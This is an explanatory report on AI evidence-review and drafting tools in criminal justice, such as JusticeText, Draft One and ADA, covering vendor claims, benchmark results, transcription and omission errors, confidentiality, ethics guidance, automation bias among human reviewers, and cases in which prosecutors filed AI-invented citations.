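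Prosecutors get the same recordings as the defence, but they can ask the officers who were there where to look. The defence usually gets the files later and with less guidance. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Swifter justice*, Michael Moore of the Indiana Public Defender Council said jail calls are the worst to review, because lawyers may get months of them without being told which passages matter. Listening to a hundred calls of up to 15 minutes each can take 25 hours, and the client may be in jail while the lawyer works through them.

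Prosecutors also have more money than public defenders. The software company JusticeText, on a page about its customer in Santa Cruz, cites a defence leader who puts the funding gap in California at more than $1 billion. Part of the gap exists because prosecutors also handle the cases of people who hire their own lawyers.

### How JusticeText works

Devshi Mehrotra and Leslie Jones-Dove founded JusticeText in 2019 to serve public defenders. A lawyer uploads a recording and gets a searchable transcript within minutes. Clicking on a word in the transcript plays the original recording from that point, as Lyle Moran explained in an early profile for the ABA Journal.

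The software also flags moments that often matter to a defence, such as arrests, sobriety tests, requests for a lawyer and Miranda warnings. Police must give a Miranda warning, which covers the right to silence and to a lawyer, before they question someone in custody. A judge will usually exclude answers that police obtained without one. If the software flags a warning at 22:14 and the questions began at 22:05, the lawyer can argue that the earlier answers should be excluded. A missing flag is weaker evidence, because another officer may have given the warning too far from that microphone. JusticeText can play several officers' videos in sync, which makes this easier to check.

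The company later added MirandaAI, an assistant that answers questions, writes summaries and builds timelines. It ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT in early 2024, when Reynolds described it in *Locked in*. A lawyer can type in a theory of the defence, and the assistant looks for moments that support or undermine it, according to Axios' *Putting AI to work for public defenders*. Looking for both is sensible because a defender needs to anticipate the prosecutor's arguments. But as with TimePilot, someone has to think of the theory first.

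Virginia's public defence agency signed a contract for nine offices in 2021, and JusticeText says Kentucky's statewide agency joined in 2023. By April 2025 the company claimed more than 70 public defender offices, including statewide systems in Tennessee, Massachusetts, Montana and North Dakota, in a conference programme from the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD, 2025). For 2026–27, Maine has set aside $32,640, according to the Maine Commission on Public Defense Services' *Procurement Justification Form*, and Riverside County is paying $175,000 for about 200 lawyers and investigators plus their support staff.

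Private lawyers who take court appointments are less likely to have AI evidence review software. One early price was $1,200 a year per lawyer, which Moore thought most of them could not justify unless the court reimbursed them. One such lawyer told Cheong and colleagues that she could not afford even Westlaw, the standard legal database.

### The claim of half the time saved

In *JusticeText*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Sonday (2025) says the software has freed up nearly 50% of users' time. She relies heavily on an interview with Mehrotra and doesn't say who measured the saving, for how many users or against what baseline, so the figure is best treated as the company's own. She also gives examples of larger savings. A Nevada investigator got through 21 body-camera videos, nearly 19 hours of footage, in two hours. In another case, a review of 157 court videos took 12 hours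 instead of an estimated 140. Brian Walker, a public defender in Oregon, gave Reynolds a lower estimate of up to 10 hours saved a week.

At normal speed, the Nevada investigator could have watched only about a tenth of the footage. She may well have picked the part that mattered, but Sonday doesn't mention anyone checking the other 17 hours. Cheong and colleagues say there are no public benchmarks that would let defender offices check vendors' performance claims.

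After using JusticeText for almost two years, Riverside's public defender told the county's supervisors that the software saves "thousands of man-hours each year", but gave no count. The software would be worth buying even if it saved far less than half of staff time. Assuming an hour of staff time costs the county $100, the licence pays for itself if the software saves 1,750 hours a year, which is less than nine hours for each lawyer and investigator. It could save that much on a single felony case. The financial case is therefore easy to believe, but it doesn't show whether the evidence review is good.

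### A police statement in Minnesota

An investigator working with public defenders in Minnesota had many hours of body-camera footage to review. She read JusticeText's transcripts of it and quickly found a critical statement by the police. The case was later dismissed.

Moran heard this from Mehrotra, and his profile doesn't include what the officer said or why the case ended. Prosecutors drop cases for many reasons, including witnesses not turning up, so the statement may not have been the cause.

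The investigator used the transcript as an index to the recording, which is the safest way to use one, because she could listen to the officer's words herself. But if the software had transcribed the statement wrongly, she would probably have missed it, and the company would not have had this example to report.

The same goes for the company's other successes. Mehrotra told Sonday that a public defender in Florida found footage that the prosecution had never introduced, showed it at trial and got a second-degree murder charge reduced to manslaughter with a weapon. In California, MirandaAI found a recording of an officer telling a defendant "This is America, you need to speak English", which helped a claim under the state's Racial Justice Act. These stories are good evidence that the tool can find useful evidence, but they don't show how often it misses it.

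### Accents, slang and other languages

A client's own words are often the most important evidence, and many clients speak in ways that speech recognition transcribes poorly. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from five large companies and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems make fewer errors, but the gap may remain.

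People make these mistakes too, with serious results. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, an essay proposing a new AI system for public defenders, describes the case of Warren Demesme, whom Louisiana police questioned about a sexual assault. According to the transcript, he asked, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". The police didn't get him one, and he confessed. A judge called his words an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" and found that he had not asked for counsel. A comma after "lawyer" makes it a plain request, and anybody who heard him would probably have understood.

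Some defenders told Cheong and colleagues that they search an AI transcript for a keyword and then play the recording at that point to check the transcript. But if the software transcribes "lawyer" as "lower", a search for "lawyer" will miss the request for one. JusticeText has offered a heat map that marks passages with poor audio. Lawyers should listen to those passages rather than rely on a search, and do the same where several people talk at once.

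Translation is harder to check. JusticeText supported ten languages in its early days, and Maine's purchase includes translation. In Mexican Spanish, "ahorita" can mean right now or in a little while. Suppose a client says "ahorita voy" on the phone at nine o'clock, and the software writes "I'm coming now". The timeline would then show him on his way to the scene at nine, although he may have meant that he would leave an hour later. A lawyer who speaks no Spanish could replay the call without noticing the error. She can use the software to help decide which calls to send to an interpreter, but she still needs one to check the translation.

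### When the defence misses something

A convicted person can challenge their conviction by arguing that their lawyer represented them poorly. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), they must show that the lawyer's work fell below a reasonable standard and that there is a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the result. If they pleaded guilty, they generally have to show that they would otherwise have gone to trial.

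An officer might admit on camera to searching a car before the driver agreed to it, and MirandaAI might leave this out of its summary. If a defence lawyer relies on the summary and her client pleads guilty, he could win a later challenge only if someone watched the recording, which the lawyer had thought was useless, and found the admission. Even then, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable for her to rely on the summary.

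A heavy workload might not excuse a defence lawyer who trusts software because she has no time to check it. The essay on the Sixth Amendment describes a California case in which a juvenile's lawyer admitted that he had too many cases to investigate properly. The appeals court found his work deficient, partly because he hadn't asked the court to replace him. The lawyer who relies on unchecked software is in much the same position, although without it she might not have reviewed the video at all.

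Under its contract with Riverside County, JusticeText takes on very little of the risk from errors. It does not warrant that transcripts and other outputs are accurate or complete, and it caps most claims at the fees the county paid over the previous 12 months. These terms are normal for software, but the defendant who could go to prison because of a mistake is not a party to the contract.

### Confidential material on a vendor's servers

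Confidentiality was the main concern of all 17 people whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed. The prosecution already has most of the body-camera footage and jail calls, because it supplied them. A prosecutor would learn far more from the defence lawyer's notes, her searches and the theories she has typed into MirandaAI.

That makes it risky for a defender to share a vendor with the police. Allometric sells AirJustice to prosecutors, and its early users also included a public defender's office. Maine is buying JusticeText through Carahsoft, which also has a deal with the maker of TimePilot. A reseller probably sees the orders but not the case files. A defender who uses a company like Allometric should find out which employees can read her searches and whether any of them also support the prosecutor's account.

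Riverside's contract doesn't make clear whether JusticeText may train models on transcripts of the county's recordings. One clause lets the company use the recordings only to provide the service, although another adds "improving" it. The contract treats transcripts and MirandaAI's answers separately and lets the company use them to improve its output. The company must still keep the county's information confidential, but a transcript of a jail call contains most of what was private about the call. "Improve" might mean only that an engineer looks into a bad answer, or it might also mean training a model, so the contract should specify which.

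Two of the defenders interviewed said that prosecutors hand over sensitive files, such as bank records and warrants that identify informants, only if the defence agrees not to put them into an AI system, even for transcription. Prosecutors have good reason to protect informants, because a leak could endanger them. But unless the ban applies to both sides, prosecutors can search the same files with their own software while the defence reads them by hand.

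Riverside's court uses a more workable order for body-camera footage. It lists who may receive the footage, including consultants and experts for either side, and doesn't mention AI. JusticeText has agreed to follow it. The order also bars defence lawyers from giving defendants identifying details of other people in the footage. Moran mentions a lawyer in Georgia who left transcripts with her clients in jail to study. Under Riverside's order, she would have to remove other people's names and addresses first.

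### What lawyers' ethics opinions require

The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, its main guidance on generative AI, in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers' existing duties require them to understand what a tool can and can't do, protect client information, supervise staff who use the tool and check its output. *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, a commentary by the software company Zuva, calls the passage on "self-learning" tools the most problematic part of the opinion. The ABA worries that such a tool could reveal one client's information when used on another's case, even inside a single firm, so it wants lawyers to get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into one. If JusticeText trains models on transcripts, lawyers who use it might have to ask every client for consent.

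Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. If a lawyer has tested a tool on some contracts and found its summaries accurate, she need not read every other contract in the set. That works for contracts because they look much alike. Audio evidence varies more, and a test on ten clear interview recordings shows little about how well the software will handle a recording of a fight in a car park. A defender would therefore need to repeat the test on the kind of audio in her own case.

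State bars have added their own guidance. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties and that the existing ones apply to lawyers in firms of every size. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* 202505 says that a vendor's promise of confidentiality isn't enough by itself, because the vendor's terms must meet the lawyer's own duty. By that standard, a lawyer in Riverside's position should ask about the clause on improving output.

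Under New York guidance, lawyers should review AI transcripts and summaries independently and know where the vendor stores the data and for how long, according to CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation professionals. If lawyers followed the advice on transcripts literally, they would lose the time the software saves. Cheong and colleagues object on these grounds to all rules that simply tell lawyers to verify everything. Checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, but checking whether software flagged the right events in 200 hours of video could require watching all of it. A better rule would require lawyers to watch every passage they rely on, the whole of any critical encounter and a random sample of the rest.

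The newest guidance, *Parity in Practice* (2026), a white paper from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), argues that defenders have an ethical duty to adopt suitable AI tools responsibly. Prosecutors already use AI to manage evidence, and some use it to review old convictions for possible resentencing. The paper also recommends written policies, staff training, vendor reviews and strict verification, as Brown (2026) reports in *Criminal defense lawyers have duty to use AI, paper argues*. A duty to use AI is easier to justify when a lawyer couldn't otherwise get through the evidence than when there is only an hour of video and enough time to watch it.

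Clients use AI too, and some bring ChatGPT's advice to meetings. On 10 February 2026, courts in New York and Michigan reached opposite conclusions about whether the other side can obtain a client's exchanges with an AI tool, according to Law Practice Today's *AI and Legal Ethics*. Until higher courts settle this, defenders should warn clients at the first meeting not to discuss their case with a chatbot.

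### Tools that defenders run themselves

New Jersey's public defender worked with Princeton University on a search tool that only the office's staff can use. It finds useful passages in past briefs and internal documents (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Princeton’s CITP and the NJ Office of the Public Defender*). The team had also tried NotebookLM, Google's question-answering tool, for legal questions, but *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that it was not accurate, verifiable or transparent enough. The finished tool returns documents that lawyers already trust, which they then read themselves.

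It doesn't review evidence, the task defenders most want help with. Of the 17 people interviewed, 16 were eager to use AI to make sense of discovery, but only three said their offices already had commercial tools for it. Cheong and colleagues suggest open models, which an office can download and run on its own machines so no client material leaves the building. They say recent models work on ordinary laptops and are good enough for sorting and summarising. Two of the co-authors, Stammbach and Henderson, build such tools. The office would still need someone to install, test and maintain the software, which is hard for a county that can't fill its lawyers' jobs. States could spread the cost by running one system for all their defenders.

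### More time for clients or more clients

Sonday and Mehrotra present JusticeText as a way to narrow the gap between public defenders and prosecutors. For evidence review, at least, their case is strong. Riverside's $175,000 would pay for perhaps one more lawyer, who could watch about 2,000 hours of video a year if she did nothing else. The licence lets 200 people upload 240 hours each a year, or 48,000 hours in total, which is more than any county will hire lawyers to watch.

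Governments may use the hours saved to raise caseloads. Walker told Reynolds that JusticeText left him free for other tasks and for "potentially taking more cases". He meant it as praise, and more cases per lawyer would help people who are waiting in jail for a lawyer. A defender who has 2,000 hours a year and spends 40 on each case can handle 50 cases. If software cuts ten hours from each, she could give every client ten more hours of interviews, site visits and argument. But a legislature could instead raise her caseload to 66 and call the shortage solved, and her clients would get no more of her time than before.

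Riverside told its supervisors that the software would free staff for case strategy and let them enter negotiations sooner. Earlier negotiations help a client whose lawyer has found the officer's mistake, but they hurt the client if the lawyer missed it because nobody watched the footage. Mehrotra says she wants to support campaigns for more defence funding as well as sell software. Offices that buy the software could help by recording how many hours it saves and how staff use them, so they have figures ready when someone proposes a higher caseload.

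## Tests of AI chronologies and case summaries

Nearly all the information about how reliable TimePilot and JusticeText are comes from their makers and customers, but researchers have tested similar software on similar work. The most similar test is a February 2025 study in which lawyers and three commercial products produced chronologies from the same ten documents.

### Lawyers against software

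Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran the study with a group of law firms. The firms supplied the documents, the questions and reference answers. Vals AI divided the reference answers into 118 checks, each for a date or an important fact, and had a language model mark every check as passed or failed. It also hired ordinary lawyers through an agency to do the same work, without telling them it was a test.

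The lawyers and Harvey Assistant both scored 80.2%. Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel scored 78.0%, and Oliver, from the startup Vecflow, scored 66.9%. With only 118 checks, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, which is too wide to tell whether the lawyers, Harvey or CoCounsel did best. The lawyers left things out too, missing about a fifth of what the law firms wanted.

The scores measure little besides omissions. A chronology passed a check if it contained the right fact, so a product could have added three invented events to an otherwise perfect list and still scored 100%. Nobody scored order or attribution separately. The scores also don't show what share of entries were correct, which a prosecutor would need to estimate the number of mistakes in a 200-entry timeline.

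Scores were lower on longer and harder documents. The three longest documents were among the four with the lowest scores. But even on a five-page labour board decision, the average score was 78.2%, and only CoCounsel found every event.

The study's questions on court transcripts also show how attribution can go wrong. One question asked how many lawyers were representing Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, when she gave evidence. Page 2 of the transcript lists three. On page 14, two more lawyers, who seemed to be there for the company, say they also represent her. The human lawyers answered three, and Vincent AI was the only product to give the correct answer of five. Across all the transcript questions, Harvey scored 77.8% and the lawyers 53.7%.

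The industry probably performs slightly worse than these results suggest. Vals AI let vendors withdraw from any task before publication, and Vincent AI's maker withdrew it from the chronology task. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

The next edition, in October 2025, covered legal research, not chronologies, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters has since had attorneys review CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander (2026), a vice president there, describes the test in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*. It is more recent, but the company was testing its own product.

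### Summaries of long case files

A criminal case file is much longer than one document. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 language models on summarising 100 civil-rights lawsuits of different lengths. The longest files had about 512,000 tokens, or very roughly 380,000 words. The researchers compared each summary with one that a legal expert had written for a public website, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. The models' instructions included the checklist.

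The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 55.3%, meaning that it left out nearly half of the checklist information that the experts had included, even though its instructions told it what to look for. Its precision was 66.6%, but models also lost marks for adding true details that the expert had left out, so this does not mean that a third of the summary was fabricated.

For 10 of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall. This fits Ian Adams's view that omission is the bigger weakness, at least for typed documents. The models did well on simple items like filing dates and badly on rare ones like settlements and related cases. That is a bad sign for criminal work, where a message that supports an alibi is usually rare too.

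The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the researchers also got a large improvement without a newer model. When the software went through the documents in pieces and filled in the checklist as it went, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top models' summaries. The comparison slightly favors the checklist because its length isn't limited like a summary's. Even so, an investigator would probably do better to ask for a full list of events first and a summary afterwards.

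Models that could take in the whole file at once still had trouble with long cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score for precision and recall was about 10% lower on the longest cases than on the shortest. GPT-5 was an exception and did slightly better on the longest cases, but its overall score was lower than Gemini's.

### Putting events in order

*LexKairos* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on how models handle time in legal text. Its ordering questions use only events with exact dates at least a day apart, so that each question has one correct answer. Pairs such as "February 2012" and 5 February 2012 are left out because nobody can say which came first.

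That is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it excludes much of what matters in a criminal case. The doorbell recording and the phone call in the invented case were two minutes apart. Many witnesses give times like "after the pub shut", and sometimes the only correct entry is that the order is unknown. A model that always picks an order could do well on *LexKairos* and still be dangerous in a murder investigation. Even within these limits, *LexKairos* found notable weaknesses in the models' knowledge of legal time rules and reasoning about procedural deadlines.

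Research on digital forensics comes closer to police evidence, but it has mostly used small or artificial cases. *GenDFIR* (2024) used language models to analyse timelines of cyber attacks. It describes its test scenarios as "synthetic and oversimplified" and excludes anti-forensics, the tricks intruders use to hide or falsify their traces. Criminals delete messages and lend each other phones, so a test without deceit is easier than a real case. The phone-database test by Khatiwala and colleagues used more realistic data, but it assumed, without checking, that the software had missed nothing.

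### The asylum interview pilot

In 2024, British officials who decide asylum claims tested an AI tool on real cases. It summarises interview transcripts, some of them 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week periods. Sixty people used the summaries in the first period and 45 in the second, and another 15 worked without them each time. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

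Technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office doesn't say how many had each problem, so readers can't separate omissions from fabrications and other mistakes.

People with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on reviewing a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. But the evaluation doesn't include the time specialists spent checking the summaries. If checking a summary against a 50-page transcript took more than 23 minutes, the department as a whole lost time. The designers left source links out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved little time because the links were missing.

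Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This is only partly reassuring, because the specialists had already removed the worst summaries. The evaluation also relies on a survey that only 26 people answered, so the 23% who weren't fully confident in the summaries were six people.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critical paper from a campaign group, warns that the risk of error is higher when the interviewee doesn't speak English as a first language. Asylum claims can also depend on whether the claimant's story is consistent. If a woman gives two different dates for her arrest and the summary includes only one, the official may not see the contradiction, which she should have a chance to explain. The same could happen with a police interview.

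### Time saved in police work

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, which drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. When Axon launched it in 2024, the company quoted an officer who said that his agency's users spent 82% less time on reports. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this claim with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured how long each of 755 reports took from opening to submission.

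The study found no significant time saving from Draft One. The main estimate was very imprecise because some reports stayed open for a very long time. Among reports finished within four hours, officers with Draft One took about two minutes longer on average, with a 95% range from six minutes saved to ten minutes lost. The other officers took about 51 minutes, so an 82% saving would have been about 42 minutes.

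About half of the officers who used Draft One still thought it had saved them time, Adams said in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an RTI International podcast for people who work in criminal justice. His co-author, Matt Barter, said in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that this was because using the tool takes less thinking, which "feels like time savings".

Axon told Proof News that its figures come from the experience of many agencies, and that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes a report, far less than the 82% time saving in Manchester but far more than the trial found. If the company's total is based on officers' impressions, the Manchester survey gives good reason to doubt it.

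The trial didn't measure whether checking the drafts used up the time saved. Adams and colleagues suggest other reasons why Draft One didn't save time overall. Many officers already used templates, and much of the work is entering names and property into a database, which Draft One didn't do.

Trials in Alaska and England give better evidence about the time spent checking AI drafts. Police in Anchorage dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and their deputy chief said that the time spent reviewing drafts had cut into the savings, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Police in Hertfordshire tried ADA, a tool that writes witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found that extra quality checks cancelled some of the gains. Adams puts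 the overall effect at 18.5 more minutes per incident, in a post by the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes AI-drafted police reports.

ADA drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. But the drafts had small errors and omissions, some caused by fabrication, and used words that witnesses don't normally use. A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, so this wording is wrongly attributed to the witness even when the facts are right. Experienced officers wrote better statements, although the tool helped people who found writing them difficult. The evaluation covered the first version of ADA, and a completely revised version was ready for trials by the time the evaluation came out.

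Checking can cancel the time that drafting software saves. Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to write a statement by hand. If software drafts it in three minutes and she spends five minutes reading the draft and five correcting it, she saves 17 minutes. If she replays the 30-minute interview instead of reading the draft, the job takes 38 minutes, eight more than writing by hand. A better model would reduce the corrections, but replaying the interview would still take 30 minutes.

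Evidence timelines differ from police reports in two ways. First, an officer can check a report partly from memory because she was there, but a prosecutor with 600 jail calls wasn't on any of them. Second, there is more time to save, since chronologies took the lawyers in the Vals AI study longer than any other task. If opening and checking each source link takes two minutes, checking a timeline of 200 entries takes nearly seven hours. That still saves a lot of time if making the timeline by hand would have taken a week, but it doesn't include searching for what the software missed.

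Some evidence also suggests that AI drafts are less accurate. In a later study by Adams and other researchers, 92 experienced police supervisors rated 80 reports without knowing which had been written with AI. They rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, equivalent to a fall from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. These ratings are the supervisors' impressions, not a count of errors against the recordings. The result could also be partly due to chance, because the supervisors rated several qualities, though the AI reports scored lower on all of them.

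### What the tests could detect

| Test | Fabrication | Omission | Order | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, chronologies | No | Yes | Not separately | Not separately |
| Dou and colleagues | Only through precision | Yes | No | For a few items, such as the parties |
| *LexKairos* | No | No | Yes, if events are at least a day apart | No |
| Home Office pilot | Combined with omission | Combined with fabrication | Not reported | Not reported |
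| Walley and Glasspoole-Bird | Yes | Yes | Only as part of the narrative | Only through choice of words |

The material in these tests was also easier than most criminal evidence. Each chronology in the Vals AI study came from a single document, so the software never had to handle separate statements from two witnesses who disagreed about when a fight began. The Hertfordshire calls were between one officer and one victim, which is much easier to transcribe than a street arrest. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, told RTI International that he wanted to know how report-writing tools handle long detective interviews and the slang of gangs and drug users.

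File size is another gap. The longest files that Dou and colleagues used had about 1,000 pages, at 400 words a page, which is one-thousandth the length of a million-page file.

### A test on closed cases

None of these studies measured the share of material helpful to the defence that the software finds. To measure it, testers need cases in which they already know what that material is. Some closed cases are suitable, especially those in which a court overturned a conviction after lawyers had gone through the whole record. Testers could give the software the file as it stood before charge, ask the questions a prosecutor would normally ask, and count how many of the known items it returned.

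Famous cases wouldn't work as tests, because the models have probably read about them. Overturned convictions are also an unusual sample, because somebody managed to find the evidence that helped the defendant. Testers should therefore add ordinary cases and pay two defence lawyers to separately read each file in full.

Comparing the two lawyers' lists would give an estimate of how many items both missed. Suppose one lawyer finds 20 helpful items and the other finds 18, with 15 on both lists. Together they have found 23, and the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15, or 24, so they probably missed about one. They may have missed more, because an item that is hard for one lawyer to spot is usually hard for the other.

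A third team should work without the software, for as many hours as a prosecutor's office would normally spend. Prosecutors say that nobody read everything even before the software, and this comparison would show whether the software finds more than an overworked office does.

The scoring should count each kind of error separately. When two witnesses disagree, a timeline should get full marks only if it includes both versions and attributes each to the right witness. When the times from two clocks are too close to show which event came first, the timeline should mark the order as uncertain. Results for bad audio, slang and translated calls should also be reported separately, because a good average could hide failures on all three.

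The test would have to be fairly large. If a tool found 45 of 50 helpful items, its true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. To distinguish a tool that finds 90% of items from one that finds 80%, the test would need about 200 items for each tool, or somewhat fewer if both were tested on the same files.

Confidentiality is probably the main reason nobody has published a test like this. Vals AI dropped a planned task on searching large collections of evidence because it couldn't get the data, and law firms were unwilling or unable to share their old work. Police files are even more sensitive, so the test would have to run inside a police force or prosecutor's office, with only the scores made public. Vendors should have to agree in advance to publication, and the testers should repeat the test whenever a vendor changes the model. In England and Wales, PoliceAI could run the test as part of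 its pilots, because police forces already hold the files from closed cases.

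## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Vendors, police and prosecutors answer most doubts about AI tools by saying that a person checks the output, and EU law requires human oversight of some systems. Hardly anyone has measured how well people check AI output when it concerns criminal evidence. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for police video, points out that earlier evaluations measured user acceptance and time saved, but not whether the output matched the footage. The best evidence on human review therefore comes from studies of doctors, forensic examiners and law students, and from court cases in which prosecutors filed citations that AI had invented.

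### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people either to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A prosecutor might believe a false entry in a timeline, or never look for a jail call that the software left out.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how wrong AI advice affects diagnosis. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with breathing failure and judge the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they saw advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Among those who also saw an image marking the parts of the X-ray behind the model's advice, which should have helped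 them spot the bias, accuracy still fell by about nine points. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, cites this experiment as evidence that explanations don't prevent over-reliance.

Training doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from missing AI errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. Half then received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

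The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer checking a timeline may be able to accept an entry with one click, but may have to find the right minute of a two-hour recording to correct it.

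A more accurate AI system can make its remaining errors harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing a timeline is a different task, but a reviewer who has just approved 60 correct entries will probably check the next one less carefully.

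It is less clear that deadlines make automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconclusive. It also describes a strict way to measure the bias, by counting how often people change a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This measure wouldn't work for a prosecutor who reads only the AI summary, because she has no first answer to change.

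### Confirmation bias among forensic examiners

Confirmation bias, which the inspectorate blamed for the one-sided intelligence about Maccabi fans, can occur without a computer. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave 53 digital-forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, with 11 traces to find. Some examiners got only the basic scenario. The others also got background information that suggested the suspect's innocence, weakly suggested guilt or strongly suggested guilt.

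The examiners whose background information suggested innocence found the fewest traces. Those with the weak hint of guilt found significantly more, according to The Justice Gap, a law magazine. Perhaps the weak hint made people search harder, while those who thought the case was already strong saw less need to. Each group had only about 13 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even examiners with identical information often disagreed.

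The background information changed what people noticed in the file, before they interpreted it. Even a fair-minded prosecutor can't correct for evidence that an examiner never wrote down. AI search could make this worse if the same person enters their theory of the case into the software and reviews the results, because the search and the review will tend to miss the same things.

### Law students checking court files

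The most relevant experiment comes from civil law. If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule against them by default, but it must first check the creditor's paperwork. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool to help with that check (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It reads a file of about 55 pages and recommends an answer on each of seven legal requirements, such as whether the evidence supports the claimed date of the last payment. The tool shows each recommendation next to the quotes it relies on, which are highlighted in the original document.

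The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the tool. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. Students with the tool judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for those without it, and were 26% faster. They caught most of the tool's mistakes. But they relied on the tool somewhat too much for every kind of mistake they missed, since students without it judged a few of the same items correctly.

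The tool's design probably explains much of this encouraging result, since a student could compare a recommendation with the quoted line in seconds. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. Otherwise, explanations can increase over-reliance.

The fixed list of requirements also made some omissions visible. If the tool found no proof of the last payment, it had to mark that requirement as unsatisfied, and a student could then look for the proof. An evidence timeline has no such list, because nobody knows in advance how many events it should contain.

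AI summaries did worse than highlighting in an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues also describe. Students worked 30% faster, with no measured loss of quality, when software highlighted the important passages in legal complaints. AI summaries alone did not improve their speed or the quality of their work. Software that directs reviewers to the original text may therefore be both safer and quicker to use than software that replaces the text with a summary.

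### Invented cases in prosecutors' filings

In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), acting for Romanian courts in extradition proceedings, submitted a document citing two judgments that don't exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. The High Court judge Sweeting (2026) traced how several people missed the error in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*. The CPS lawyer who reviewed the document didn't check the citations properly, and nine days later a junior barrister repeated them in a second document. Nobody noticed in September, when another judge read the papers and gave permission to appeal.

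The defence lawyers told the CPS on 3 February 2026, eight months after the first document, that they couldn't find the cases. The junior barrister had also failed to find them and told the CPS shortly before. By then the prosecution's lawyers had dropped both citations from their latest written argument without telling the court why.

The CPS said the citations had probably come from AI and called the lawyer's failure to check them the critical failing. Managers reviewed 78 of the lawyer's other cases and found no similar problem. The false citations didn't affect the appeals, which the court dismissed in July 2026. The CPS's explanation is only partly reassuring, because the lawyer's check was the safeguard, and it failed even though managers thought the lawyer's work was otherwise good.

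The profession was already discussing the danger. On 6 June 2025, three days after the CPS document and six days before the barrister's, the High Court ruled on two cases involving the actual or suspected use of unchecked AI output. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp describes a fake citation or quotation as the typical problem.

The AI errors that prosecutors in Nevada County, California, have admitted were also in legal citations. They affected four criminal cases, according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. A brief in Kyle Kjoller's bail case cited eight cases, but three didn't exist and the brief misdescribed three more, according to *California Courts Send Clear Message*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. A judge noticed the errors in one filing, while the public defender's office and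 Civil Rights Corps, a non-profit law firm, noticed those in Kjoller's.

The district attorney at first admitted to AI errors in only one filing and said the other mistakes were human. In February 2026 his office conceded that the brief in Kjoller's case bore "all the markings" of AI. The office audited 18 months of its own filings and found some other minor citation mistakes, which it did not attribute to AI.

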